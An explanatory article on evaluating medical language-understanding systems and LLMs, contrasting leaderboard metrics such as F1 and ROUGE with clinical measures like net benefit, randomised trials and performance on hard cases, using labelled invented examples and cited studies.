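# Why medical language-understanding systems must be judged by their effect on users and care, not by leaderboard scores

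## What are medical language-understanding systems, and why do medicine and computer science evaluate them differently?

Medical language-understanding systems are computer programs that interpret or produce clinical text, such as doctors' notes, radiology reports, discharge letters and patients' typed questions about their own health. Older systems use hand-written rules and medical dictionaries. Many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise and give advice. Research on both belongs to natural language processing (NLP), a branch of computer science. The end users, the people who act on the output, are mostly clinicians, medical researchers, clinical coders and patients.

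Computer scientists usually rank such systems by their scores on a shared set of test items. Medicine traditionally judges a treatment or device by whether it makes patients better off, or at least helps the people who look after them. By that standard a high laboratory score is an early step, so the two fields can reach different conclusions about the same software.

### Kinds of system and their users

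Extraction systems turn free text into data that a computer can count. In *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023) were the end users of their own system. They needed to identify which of the 2,512 patients in a trial had a documented goals-of-care discussion, a conversation about what a seriously ill patient wants from treatment. The system screened the notes, and human readers completed the review. This method had a sensitivity of 92.6% (the share of true cases that it caught) and saved the readers many hours.

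Screening systems search records for people who qualify for a test or programme. Taira, Garlid and Speier (2023) give the example of lung cancer in *Design considerations for a hierarchical semantic compositional framework for medical natural language understanding*. Such a system uses smoking histories to identify candidates for screening, and its end users are the staff who invite those patients.

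*Large language models in medicine* lists registered trials of the remaining kinds of system. Documentation systems write clinical text. An American trial with a target of 1,015 participants set out to test whether the delivery of care improves when hospital doctors use an LLM to help with discharge summaries. Decision support systems give clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. A Turkish trial was designed to test whether GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, can predict who will need intensive care after surgery, which an anaesthetist would want to know. Patient-facing systems advise the public directly. A German trial planned to recruit 600 people to find out whether laypeople judge medical urgency better with ChatGPT or with a symptom checker.

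The same LLM could be used in all of these systems, but its mistakes would affect different people in each. According to *Natural language processing for disease phenotyping in UK primary care records*, a 5% error rate may be tolerable in research but not when a doctor is planning one patient's treatment.

### Terms from the laboratory and from the clinic

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score. Scoring requires a reference standard, which is the set of answers that count as right. Experts usually write this standard, and they don't always agree. Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues (1999), in *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction from radiology reports*, had 24 physicians read chest radiograph reports and judge whether certain conditions were present. The reliability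 of a single rater averaged 0.80, where 1 would be perfect, and ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 for individual conditions. Some apparent system errors may therefore reflect the annotators' uncertainty.

The 95% confidence interval around that 0.80 was 0.79 to 0.81. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the quantity being measured. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Small samples give wide intervals, and two systems one point apart on a leaderboard may have intervals that overlap almost entirely.

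Medicine's strongest method for showing an effect is the randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign patients, clinicians or whole clinics to use the system or go without it, so that, apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in whether they use it. *Making effective use of healthcare data using data-to-text technology* (2018) calls such trials the "gold standard" for evaluating software meant to improve health.

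Trials often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Suppose 20 of 100 patients relapse with a system in use and 25 of 100 without it. The odds are 20/80 and 25/75, and the odds ratio is 0.75. (A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio of the plain risks, 20% to 25%, is 0.8, so an odds ratio can make an effect look a little larger than it is.)

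The event may be a process measure, which describes how clinicians delivered care, such as whether a treatment plan was appropriate. It may also be a patient outcome, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. Process measures are quicker to collect, but improvements in them may not lead to better outcomes.

### The case for judging by effects on care

Taira and colleagues, who work in medical imaging informatics in Los Angeles, devote most of their paper to a design for medical language software. In a short passage on evaluation, they also claim that evaluating a medical system has to go far beyond the technical tests usual in general NLP.

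They start from what each field counts as a contribution. They describe computing as data-centric. Researchers earn credit for a model that accounts for more data or supports more applications, so they set broad tasks, give everyone the same training and test data, and rank the results by contingency statistics such as precision and recall, which are computed from counts of right and wrong outputs. A leaderboard works well for finding out which method handles a kind of data best, because that comparison requires testing every method on the same data.

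An applied field builds software for one application at a time, and the application supplies the criterion. For medicine, that criterion is the effect on clinical care. Taira and colleagues also complain that researchers rarely report how their systems handle difficult test cases, and they point out that a medical system stays under scrutiny for as long as anyone uses it. They suggest questions of this sort:

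- In how many patient cases did anyone use the system?
- How much time and labour did it save?
- How much longer did users need to review a patient's record?
- How often did it agree with the expert during actual care?
- How many unexpected results led to bad outcomes for patients?
- How often did it improve outcomes?
- How often did it fail to give a satisfactory answer, or a reasonable explanation?
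- How responsive are the developers when users report errors?
- How confident are clinicians in using it?

Only agreement with the expert resembles a benchmark score, and even that is measured in live care rather than on stored test data. Several of the other questions can be answered with little more than a usage log or a survey. Whether the system improves outcomes is much harder to answer than it looks, because nobody can see what would have happened to the same patient without it. Counting good results case by case is therefore not enough, and the evaluation needs a comparison group, preferably a randomised one.

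Taira and colleagues attribute much of the difference to professional culture. Computer scientists tend to be generalists, who want an algorithm that works on a broad class of data. Informaticians, who build and run information systems for medicine, work more like specialists and follow one task through every situation where it arises. A hospital that needs one task done properly may not care how general the algorithm is.

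This argument has no experiment behind it. The authors' prototype, for descriptions of tumours in radiology reports, was still in development, and they published no answers to their questions about it. They also have a stake in the argument, since they favour hand-built models of medical knowledge over the deep-learning models that dominated NLP at the time. But their point about evaluation doesn't depend on that preference, because a hospital can ask the same questions about an LLM.

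A better objection is that this contrast between the fields is too sharp. Computer scientists have long distinguished intrinsic evaluation, which tests a component by itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which tests what the component contributes to another task. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) traces the distinction to 1994 and illustrates it with a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. The parser's accuracy is an intrinsic measure, and its effect on a larger program that finds answers in text is an extrinsic one. But finding intrinsic measures that correlate with extrinsic ones was still an open problem in 2020. If benchmark scores reliably predicted usefulness, a hospital could rely on a leaderboard alone. Even the extrinsic evaluations in these examples usually measure a component's effect on other software, rather than its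 effect in a clinic.

In a clinic, users can reject a system's answers. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an LLM inside the electronic record system of an academic medical centre, where staff could give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They treat a thumbs down as a rejection and note that users may reject a correct answer because it doesn't fit their situation or the style they expected. This measure is limited by sparse and uneven feedback. Users rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (about 1.6%) between September 2025 and April 2026, and doctors in training used the system often but seldom left feedback.

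### Levels of clinical evaluation

Taira and colleagues cite work from outside NLP for the idea that evaluation has levels. The oldest is *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), where Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury divided the evaluation of medical scans into six steps: technical quality, diagnostic accuracy, effect on the doctor's thinking, effect on treatment, effect on the patient's health, and value to society. A scan can succeed at one step and achieve nothing at a later one, for example by accurately diagnosing a disease that nobody can treat.

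Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, start instead from the phases of drug trials.

| Phase | For a drug | For AI software in healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Develop the compound; test it in the laboratory and in animals | Study users' needs and workflow; check the data; build the algorithm and measure its performance |
| 1 | Find the best dose; identify toxic effects | Tune the algorithm for its setting, weighing false alarms against misses; test usability |
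| 2 | Look for early signs of efficacy and for side effects | Let the intended users try it in a medical setting under controlled conditions |
| 3 | Run a clinical trial | Run a clinical trial, watching for harm and for overtrust |
| 4 | Keep watch after the drug is on sale | Keep watch after deployment |

A benchmark score belongs near the top of this table. At the corresponding stage no human being has yet taken the drug.

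The analogy has a limit, which Park and colleagues acknowledge. A drug acts on the body whatever the doctor thinks of it. Decision support acts only through a person who has to notice the advice, understand it and do something about it. They therefore want phase 3 trials to compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, since a contest between clinicians and the software alone wouldn't show what the tool does for its users. They also advise developers not to evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases. (All six authors worked for IBM, so the advice covered their own employer.)

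### How medicine came by its benchmarks

Competitive scoring came to medical NLP from outside medicine. Between 1987 and 1998, the US government sponsored the Message Understanding Conferences, where teams competed to extract names, events and relations from text. In *Extracting Information from Textual Documents in the Electronic Health Record*, Meystre, Savova and colleagues (2008) credit these conferences with fostering much of the work on information extraction and producing evaluation methods that biomedicine later adopted.

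Friedman and Hripcsak (1998), in *Evaluating Natural Language Processors in the Clinical Domain*, found that developers had described a number of clinical systems but evaluated few of them. The evaluated systems had good reported results, but poor methods often made the results less reliable. They drew up criteria for better studies and looked to the conferences for lessons. Under criteria in this line of work, evaluators should state their objective, the sample size, the number of experts who made the reference standard, and the confidence intervals around the scores.

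Clinical shared tasks came next. *Text Mining for Translational Bioinformatics* defines a shared task as one in which the participants agree on a task, a data set and a way of scoring. Meystre and colleagues counted three on clinical text by 2008. One was to assign diagnosis codes to radiology reports. Another was to remove identifying details from discharge summaries, and the best systems scored in the high 90s out of 100 on F-measure, which combines precision and recall. The third was to determine from a discharge summary whether a patient smoked, and the best scores were in the 80s. The smoking and de-identification tasks came from the i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) programme. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses* lists its later rounds, which covered obesity and its 15 most common accompanying conditions, then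 medications, then medical problems, tests and treatments. In a 2018 successor, teams selected patients for clinical trials.

These contests made it easier to compare results. Hospitals keep their notes private, so each laboratory had been working on its own small collection. In a 2011 editorial reported by HealthExec, Wendy Chapman and colleagues credited shared tasks with releasing annotated data, setting common metrics and showing how well the best systems could do. They also warned that turning the results into usable applications would require work with end users and clinicians. Hirschman (2012) concluded from an i2b2 task on coreference (deciding which phrases refer to the same thing) that the field needed an extrinsic evaluation on a clinical task. The i2b2 rounds on obesity and medications were also limited because their discharge summaries came from a single hospital network, Partners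 HealthCare.

Few systems were used outside the laboratories that built them. One exception was MedLEE, an extraction system in regular use at New York Presbyterian Hospital, where it supplied data to a decision-support system. When researchers moved it to another institution, its performance dropped slightly, then recovered after some adjustment.

*Using clinical Natural Language Processing for health outcomes research* (Velupillai and colleagues, 2018) traces part of the problem to the unit of measurement. NLP researchers typically score words, sentences and documents, while clinical researchers study patients and populations. A system can read 99 of a record's 100 sentences correctly and still be wrong about the patient if the one it misreads contains the diagnosis. The paper calls for more rigorous evaluation and offers a minimal protocol for reporting it.

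### How far practice lags

The call has had little visible effect in cancer research. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 studies from January 2014 to March 2024. The yearly number of studies grew from 4 in 2014 to 43 in 2023. About 71% of the studies used documents from one institution. Only 25 compared the system with current practice, and these reported potential benefits such as more complete data and faster extraction. None measured usefulness or impact in real clinical practice.

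The finding of zero impact studies needs some care in interpretation. The review covers methods from before the wide use of generative AI, so we can't use it to judge how today's LLM products perform. Also, 77% of the studies concerned information extraction, some of it for research, where a good score against a sound reference standard may be most of what the end user needs. The lack of a single impact study is harder to excuse for systems meant for patient care. Restricted access to clinical notes, which 39 studies reported, was part of the problem. Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems*, add that an organisation needs an incentive to use and maintain a system, which benchmarks don't provide.

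LLM research began with a similar imbalance. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The rest relied on material such as examination questions and invented cases. Nearly half (44.5%) tested medical knowledge, 95.4% used accuracy as a main measure, and 4.6% assessed practical deployment issues. Four studies dealt with clinical note-taking and one with writing prescriptions. The reviewers sorted the studies by title and abstract, with GPT-4's help, and read the methods sections only to settle disagreements. The 5% may therefore be somewhat off, but only a very large error would change the finding that few studies used real patient data.

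More recent reviews of single specialties report higher shares of studies using real patient data. The share was 24.1% of 187 studies in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (for another 25.7%, the reviewers couldn't tell) and 32% of 31 studies in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*. These reviews cover different fields and apply their own definitions, so they don't establish a trend. Even a study that uses real data may not test real use, because a researcher can score an LLM on patient records without any clinician seeing the output.

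The shortage of clinical studies also makes benchmark scores hard to interpret. Taira and colleagues observe that developers often can't estimate how accurate a system has to be for a given task until it has gone through several rounds of efficacy and outcome studies. Without those studies, a developer whose system scores 92 can't tell whether it is accurate enough.

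## What do precision, recall and F1 measure, and what do they leave out?

Precision, recall and F1 are the scores researchers most often report for systems that extract information from clinical text. They don't measure how much harm each kind of error does or whether anybody acts on the output, so one system can be much more useful to a hospital than another with the same F1.

In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 radiology reports, and 200 of them describe a lung nodule that needs follow-up. System A flags 180 of those 200 reports and 60 others that describe no such nodule. System B flags 150 of the 200 and 17 others.

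### The two-by-two table

Each report belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the system flagged it and whether the reference standard lists a nodule. These are the counts for system A:

| | Nodule needing follow-up | No such nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 true positives (TP) | 60 false positives (FP) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 9,740 true negatives (TN) | 9,760 |
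| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real nodules that the system flags. Medicine calls it sensitivity. For A it is 180/200, or 0.90.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right. Medicine calls it positive predictive value. For A it is 180/240, or 0.75.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of reports without a nodule that the system leaves alone. For A it is 9,740/9,800, or 0.994.
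- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For A it is 0.82.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. If a system has perfect precision and a recall of 0.10, the ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. A system can't get a high F1 here by flagging only one obvious case or by flagging everything.

System B has a recall of 0.75, a precision of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.998. Its F1 is also 0.82, so a leaderboard would rank the two systems equally, even though A misses 20 patients and B misses 50.

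F1 can also be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which gives a missed nodule and a false alarm the same weight. A and B tie because their ratios of errors to correct flags are almost the same. A made 80 errors in total and 180 correct flags, while B made 67 errors and 150 correct flags.

The formula doesn't include true negatives. This is convenient for text, because there is no clear way to count the non-nodules on a page. Leaving out true negatives also avoids a well-known problem with accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right. A is 99.2% accurate and B is 99.3% accurate, but a program that flagged nothing would still be 98% accurate. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* gives a similar example, in which an event happens to 1% of people and anyone can be 99% accurate by predicting that it never happens.

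Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that recall measures, in hindsight, the share of patients with the condition whom the system flagged. A clinician who sees a flag doesn't yet know whether the patient has the condition, and needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct.

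### The effect of prevalence

Precision depends on how common the finding is. Suppose another hospital uses the same systems, and only 20 of its 10,000 reports describe a nodule needing follow-up. If A still catches 90% of the nodules and wrongly flags about 0.6% of the other reports, it finds 18 nodules and raises about 61 false alarms. Its precision is 18/79, or about 0.23, so more than three-quarters of its flags are wrong.

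F1 also falls, from 0.82 to 0.36 for program A and from 0.82 to 0.57 for program B, although neither program has changed. Scores from test sets with different shares of positive cases are therefore not comparable, and a developer who fills a test set with positive examples will report a precision that users may never get in practice.

*Assessing the Performance of Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems* (Canales, Menke and colleagues, 2021) evaluated an extraction system on records from several Spanish hospitals. The team included staff of Savana, the company that makes the system. They planned to test it on 249 positive and 270 negative examples of asthma, because asthma appeared in about 48.5% of the target population's records. The system's precision for asthma was 0.94. This is a fair estimate for that population, but the same error rates would give a lower precision in a general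 clinic, where fewer patients have asthma.

In theory, recall and specificity don't depend on prevalence. But a new hospital may also have different patients and writing habits, so the system's error rates need testing there as well.

Supporters of F1 regard its focus on positive cases as a strength. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* cites a study of prenatal screening for trisomy (an extra chromosome), in which most pregnancies were unaffected. Standard screening had poor sensitivity, yet it scored well on accuracy and AUC. AUC is the chance that a system gives a higher risk to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it. Van Calster and colleagues reject the criticism of AUC. They say it correctly measures how well a system ranks people, even when the condition is rare, but that no AUC is high enough to prove a system useful. Both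 sides have a point, but neither F1 nor AUC accounts for how serious each kind of error is, which a hospital needs to know to choose between A and B.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin introduced a way of including that cost in 2006. It starts with a question for the clinician: how likely would a nodule have to be before you would order the follow-up? The answer is the threshold probability, *p*. A clinician who says 10% is willing to follow up ten patients to find one nodule, and so accepts nine false alarms for each real case. For that clinician one false alarm costs one-ninth as much as finding one nodule is worth. In general the cost is *p*/(1 − *p*), and the formula subtracts it for every false alarm:

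Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

N is the total number of patients or, in this example, reports. At a threshold of 10%, A has a net benefit of 0.0180 − 0.0060/9, or 0.0173, and B has a net benefit of 0.0150 − 0.0017/9, or 0.0148. Per 10,000 reports, A's net benefit equals that of finding 173 nodules with no false alarms, and B's equals that of finding 148 with none.

A finds 30 more nodules than B but raises 43 more false alarms. A is therefore better unless the harm of one false alarm is more than about 0.7 (30/43) times the benefit of finding one nodule. B is better only for clinicians who would want at least a 41% chance that a suspected nodule is real before following it up.

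Decision curve analysis repeats the calculation over a range of plausible thresholds and plots the results alongside those for following up everybody and following up nobody. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies it to software that screens for opioid misuse, with thresholds from 5% to 50%. Following up nobody has a net benefit of zero, and a system does better than that only if its precision is higher than the threshold *p*. At the hospital where nodules are rare, A's precision is 0.23, so a clinician there with a threshold of 30% would do better to ignore A.

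Assel and Vickers (2025) compared net benefit with F1 in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*. They invented four tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have, and assumed that doctors would do 10 to 20 biopsies to find one cancer.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.111 |
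| Sensitive | 90% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.144 |
| Highly sensitive | 95% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.146 |
| Extremely sensitive | 99% | 47% | 0.48 | 0.151 |

The test with the highest F1 misses 40% of the cancers, and its net benefit is the same as that of giving every patient a biopsy without testing. A direct count supports the ranking by net benefit. For every 10,000 patients, replacing the "sensitive" test with the "highly sensitive" one adds 900 biopsies and finds 100 more cancers, which is nine biopsies for each extra cancer, a ratio these doctors would accept.

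A version of the score called F-beta can give recall more weight, but researchers seldom use it. Assel and Vickers found 13,531 records in PubMed, the medical literature database, for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score". In the nodule example, F2 correctly ranks A above B, by 0.87 to 0.78. But when nodules are rare, F2 ranks B higher, by 0.67 to 0.57. This is the wrong order for a clinician willing to follow up to 20 patients to find one nodule, because finding A's three extra nodules requires about 47 extra follow-ups, or 16 each. Assel and Vickers found the same problem with their cancer tests, which F3 ranked correctly at a prevalence of 20% but incorrectly at 12.5%.

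Assel and Vickers chose their scenario to expose a weakness in F1, so it doesn't show how often F1 picks the wrong system in practice. Vickers also has a stake in net benefit, as one of its inventors, and co-wrote the paper by Van Calster and colleagues. That paper checks 32 measures for two properties, and F1 is the only one with neither. The first is a clear purpose, which means that a measure should either describe statistical performance or properly weigh the consequences of errors. F1 falls in between because it leaves out the true negatives. The second is that a model with the correct probabilities should, on average, get the best score.

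ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, illustrates the second property. Its estimates were too low for the patients in the study, and correcting them made F1 and accuracy worse. This objection is weaker for a simple extraction system, which outputs yes or no and so has no probabilities to correct. The objection about costs applies to any system whose flags lead to treatment or tests.

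Net benefit also has weaknesses. Clinicians have to agree on a threshold, or at least a range. For surgery on ovarian tumours, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%, and the right threshold can also vary with the patient's wishes. The formula gives the same value to finding any nodule. It is still calculated from the same table, on the assumption that somebody acts on every flag.

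### Flags that nobody acts on

Clinicians can ignore a flag. Suppose they act on half of A's flags and 90% of B's, perhaps because a quarter of A's flags are wrong and clinicians have stopped trusting it. If they are equally likely to ignore right and wrong flags, 90 patients with nodules get follow-up through A and 135 through B, which reverses the ranking. B now also causes fewer needless follow-ups, about 15 to A's 30, so it is better at every threshold. Clinicians would have to act on 75% of A's flags for it to match B on nodules followed up.

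These acceptance rates are invented, like the rest of the example, and no one could estimate the real ones from the two-by-two table. They depend on who receives the flag, how busy that person is and what the last few flags were like. A hospital can measure them only by watching people use the system. It would also need to know how many of the nodules its staff would have followed up anyway, because those patients gain nothing from either program.

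### How good is the reference standard?

All four cells also depend on the reference standard being right. Suppose the annotators overlooked 20 nodules, and A flagged all of them while B flagged none. The corrected table gives A an F1 of 0.87 and B an F1 of 0.78. The annotators' mistakes affected only 0.2% of the reports, but when a finding is rare, even that few wrong labels can hide a clear difference between systems.

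As a standard check on annotation, Canales and colleagues had two annotators at each hospital label the same records independently, and a third expert settled disagreements. Agreement, measured as the F1 of one annotator scored against the other, ranged from 0.88 for omalizumab, an asthma drug with a distinctive name, to 0.60 for total IgE, a blood test. The system also did worst on total IgE, with an F1 of 0.64. The records may be ambiguous about this test, or the annotators' instructions may have been poor. In either case, the 0.64 is hard to interpret as a measure of the software.

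A system can score higher than the level of agreement between annotators, which researchers sometimes treat as a ceiling. For asthma itself, the annotators agreed at only 0.77, while the system scored 0.95 against the final labels. This can happen when the third expert removes the annotators' careless errors.

Sample size also limits how precisely a test can estimate these scores, and for recall only the positive cases count. With 200 nodules, A's recall of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.94, and B's recall of 0.75 has an interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.81. With 20 nodules, the intervals are about 0.68 to 0.99 and 0.51 to 0.91, which overlap so much that the test couldn't separate the two systems, even with 10,000 reports. In the asthma study, human annotators found only 27 mentions of omalizumab, so the system's recall of 0.78 for that drug had an interval of 0.58 to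 0.91.

The interval can also reveal a misprint. For a combination inhaler (salmeterol with fluticasone), Canales and colleagues report a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.96. But that precision and recall give an F1 of 0.69, which falls within the printed interval of 0.60 to 0.76. A reader who saw only the printed F1 would think the system handled this drug very well, when it missed almost half of the mentions.

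The scores also don't measure whether the report is right about the patient. The annotators in the nodule example read reports, so the reference standard records what the radiologist wrote. If the radiologist overlooked a nodule on the scan, a system that finds no nodule in the report counts as correct.

### Twenty measures in 77 papers

Published evaluations often leave out the information readers need for these checks. *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts* (Kersloot, van Putten and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 77 papers on systems that link phrases in clinical notes to standard medical codes. The papers used twenty different performance measures. Recall appeared in 68 papers, precision in 66 and the F-score in 57, but only 6 gave specificity.

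The twenty measures are a little less varied than they seem. Eleven of them appeared in only one paper each, and some are the same ratio under different names. "Fallout" and "false positive rate" have identical formulas, and so do "undergeneration" and "false negative rate". The different names still make papers harder to compare.

Only 12 of the 77 papers printed the two-by-two table. Kersloot and colleagues use an extreme case to show why the table matters. In a test of 100 records with one true positive and 99 true negatives, the F-score is a perfect 1 but rests on a single patient. In 24 papers the researchers compared their system with others, but only 4 of those tested whether the difference could be due to chance. In 22 papers they reported no test on records the system hadn't seen. The review ends with papers from 2019, so it describes the field's practice before LLMs. It also gives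 little evidence of how good the systems were, because the reviewers didn't analyse the scores.

### Scoring generated text by word overlap

A system that writes summaries or letters needs another kind of score, because either can be written acceptably in many ways. The easiest method is to count the words shared by the generated text and a human-written reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is roughly the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE is a similar family of scores from summarization research. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

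Metrics that count shared words, such as ROUGE and BLEU, are a poor guide to whether two texts mean the same thing. If the reference is "no evidence of a lung nodule", the output "evidence of a lung nodule" has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.91, although it would send a healthy patient for a scan. "Nodules are absent" means nearly the same thing as the reference but scores zero because the two have no exact word in common. *Foundation metrics for evaluating effectiveness of healthcare conversations powered by generative AI* (Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two sentences that both recommend exercise and a balanced diet for a healthy heart, with a BLEU score of 0.39 and a ROUGE score of 0.13.

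In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared such scores with clinicians' judgement of harm. Working with 1,600 patient records from a New York hospital, they trained an LLM to write the note that an emergency department sends with a patient being admitted to a ward. The LLM's notes scored much higher than the physicians' own on ROUGE-2 (0.322 against 0.088). They also scored higher on BERTScore, which compares words by meaning rather than spelling, and on an automatic check of consistency with the source records.

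Three emergency physicians then read both notes for 50 patients. They rated safety from 1 (a life-threatening risk) to 5 (no identified risk), assuming nobody would correct the note before using it. The physicians' notes averaged 4.50 and the LLM's notes 4.06, although the LLM's notes had scored higher on ROUGE. No note received a 1. But the LLM's notes received a 2 in 13 of 150 ratings for the risk from missing information and in 11 of 150 for the risk from faulty logic. The physicians' notes received no 2s for either.

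The reference notes partly explain this result. The research team had spent 200 hours improving the hospital's old handoff notes, and used the improved notes both to train the LLM and to score it. The LLM had learned the style of the reference notes, which the physicians hadn't seen. This makes the ROUGE result unfair to the physicians, and the same problem could arise wherever developers write their own references. The three raters had also helped improve the notes, but any resulting bias probably favoured the LLM, so it is unlikely to explain the gap in safety. Their ratings are still predictions of harm, since the study didn't follow any patients after a handoff.

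Other comparisons give mixed results. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) found a correlation of only about 0.2 between automatic scores and physicians' preferences, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, a pilot study, also found low correlations with experts' scores. But *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), on a system for reporting a type of CT scan, found correlations of about 0.5 between BLEU or ROUGE-L and clinicians' preferences, and slightly weaker ones with their ratings of safety. The paper considers the scores useful for a quick look at completeness, but still recommends that experts check safety and correctness.

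Some of the disagreement may depend on which reports are compared. *RadEval* (2025) tested automatic scores against radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors. Across all the generated reports, neither BLEU nor ROUGE had a significant relationship with the number of errors, and one score based on clinical labels was higher for reports with more errors. But among reports about the same patient's images, a higher BLEU score went with fewer of these errors. So BLEU may help a developer choose between drafts of one report, even if a hospital can't use it to judge whether a report is safe.

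Radiologists' error counts are imperfect too. Developers often check new scoring methods against the ReXVal data set, in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 generated reports. According to *ReEvalMed* (2025), the six error categories don't adequately cover the size of a finding or how certain the radiologist was about it. Both matter when a clinician decides whether to follow up a nodule.

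Discharge summaries are harder to score because the reference contains facts the system had no way to know. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split physicians' summaries of 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 facts. Only 18.8% of these had identifiable support in the earlier notes, which were all that the LLMs received. Much of the rest may have come from decisions made on the day of discharge, such as follow-up plans, or from talking to the patient. An LLM that reproduced every supported fact would still have a recall of only about 19%.

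Dua and colleagues then measured how well two LLMs agreed with the physicians on supported and unsupported facts separately. For both LLMs, ROUGE-L and BLEU tracked agreement on the unsupported facts more closely than agreement on the supported ones. A developer trying to raise these scores could therefore train a system to guess at plans it has never seen. Another LLM extracted and checked the facts, so the 18.8% is only as reliable as that LLM. Graders can avoid word matching by using a written list of what a good answer must contain, but such rubrics have problems too.

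### Where the counts are useful

Precision and recall work well for comparing methods on the same data, as long as the test has enough positive cases and the reference standard is sound. They can also rule a system out early. If a program finds only 30% of the nodules in stored reports, there is little reason to trial it as a safety net. After a software update, recall on a fixed set of reports is easy to recheck, and a drop is a warning that something has broken.

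Some research needs little more than precision and recall. A researcher who wants to know how many patients have nodules can use them to correct for system A's errors. System A flagged 240 reports. Multiplying 240 by its precision (0.75) and dividing by its recall (0.90) gives 200, the true number. The correction works only if the error rates hold for the new records, but system A doesn't have to be right about any particular patient.

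Kersloot and colleagues recommend reporting F1 together with precision and recall, while Assel and Vickers want researchers to stop using it. Publishing the two-by-two table makes this dispute less important, because anyone with the four counts can calculate F1, or use their own hospital's prevalence and threshold to calculate net benefit. But the table doesn't show which patients were in each cell, and 20 nodules missed at random are a different problem from 20 missed because the radiologist worded the finding unusually.

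## Why do difficult test cases need their own evaluation?

Difficult cases are usually a small part of a test set, so a system can fail most of them and still get a high score. A case is difficult if its language or clinical situation is unusual, ambiguous or incomplete enough to make errors likely. In this invented test, 950 of the 1,000 cases are easy and 50 are hard:

| | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Overall score | Hard cases failed |
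|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 931 (98%) | 20 (40%) | 95.1% | 30 |
| System D | 912 (96%) | 39 (78%) | 95.1% | 11 |

C and D would tie on a leaderboard, but at a referral hospital where a fifth of the cases are hard, the same error rates would give C a score of 86.4% and D 92.4%.

A system that makes no errors on 50 hard test cases could still have a true failure rate of about 6% on such cases. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for 50 cases it gives 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 hard cases without a failure. If 5% of cases are hard, a random sample would need about 6,000 cases to include that many, so evaluators usually have to collect hard cases on purpose.

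### Hard language and hard medicine

Some cases are hard to read, and others are hard to judge even after a perfect reading. The notes in this table are invented.

| Difficulty | Note | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "No fever, cough or chest pain." | Applying "no" only to the fever |
| Hedging | "Cannot exclude early pneumonia." | Recording pneumonia as a fact |
| Time order | "Warfarin stopped after the bleed, restarted last week." | Listing the patient as off warfarin |
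| Ambiguous abbreviation | "Known MS, repeat echo booked." | Reading multiple sclerosis instead of mitral stenosis, a heart valve disease |
| Copied-forward text | "Day 2 after surgery, drain in place," pasted into the note for day 6 | Recording a drain that a nurse has since removed |
| Rare disease | "Third attack of severe abdominal pain this year. Scans normal. Dark urine." | Settling on irritable bowel and missing porphyria, a rare metabolic disease |
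| Missing information | "I have type 1 diabetes and keep vomiting. Can it wait until Monday?" | Giving reassurance without knowing the blood glucose |
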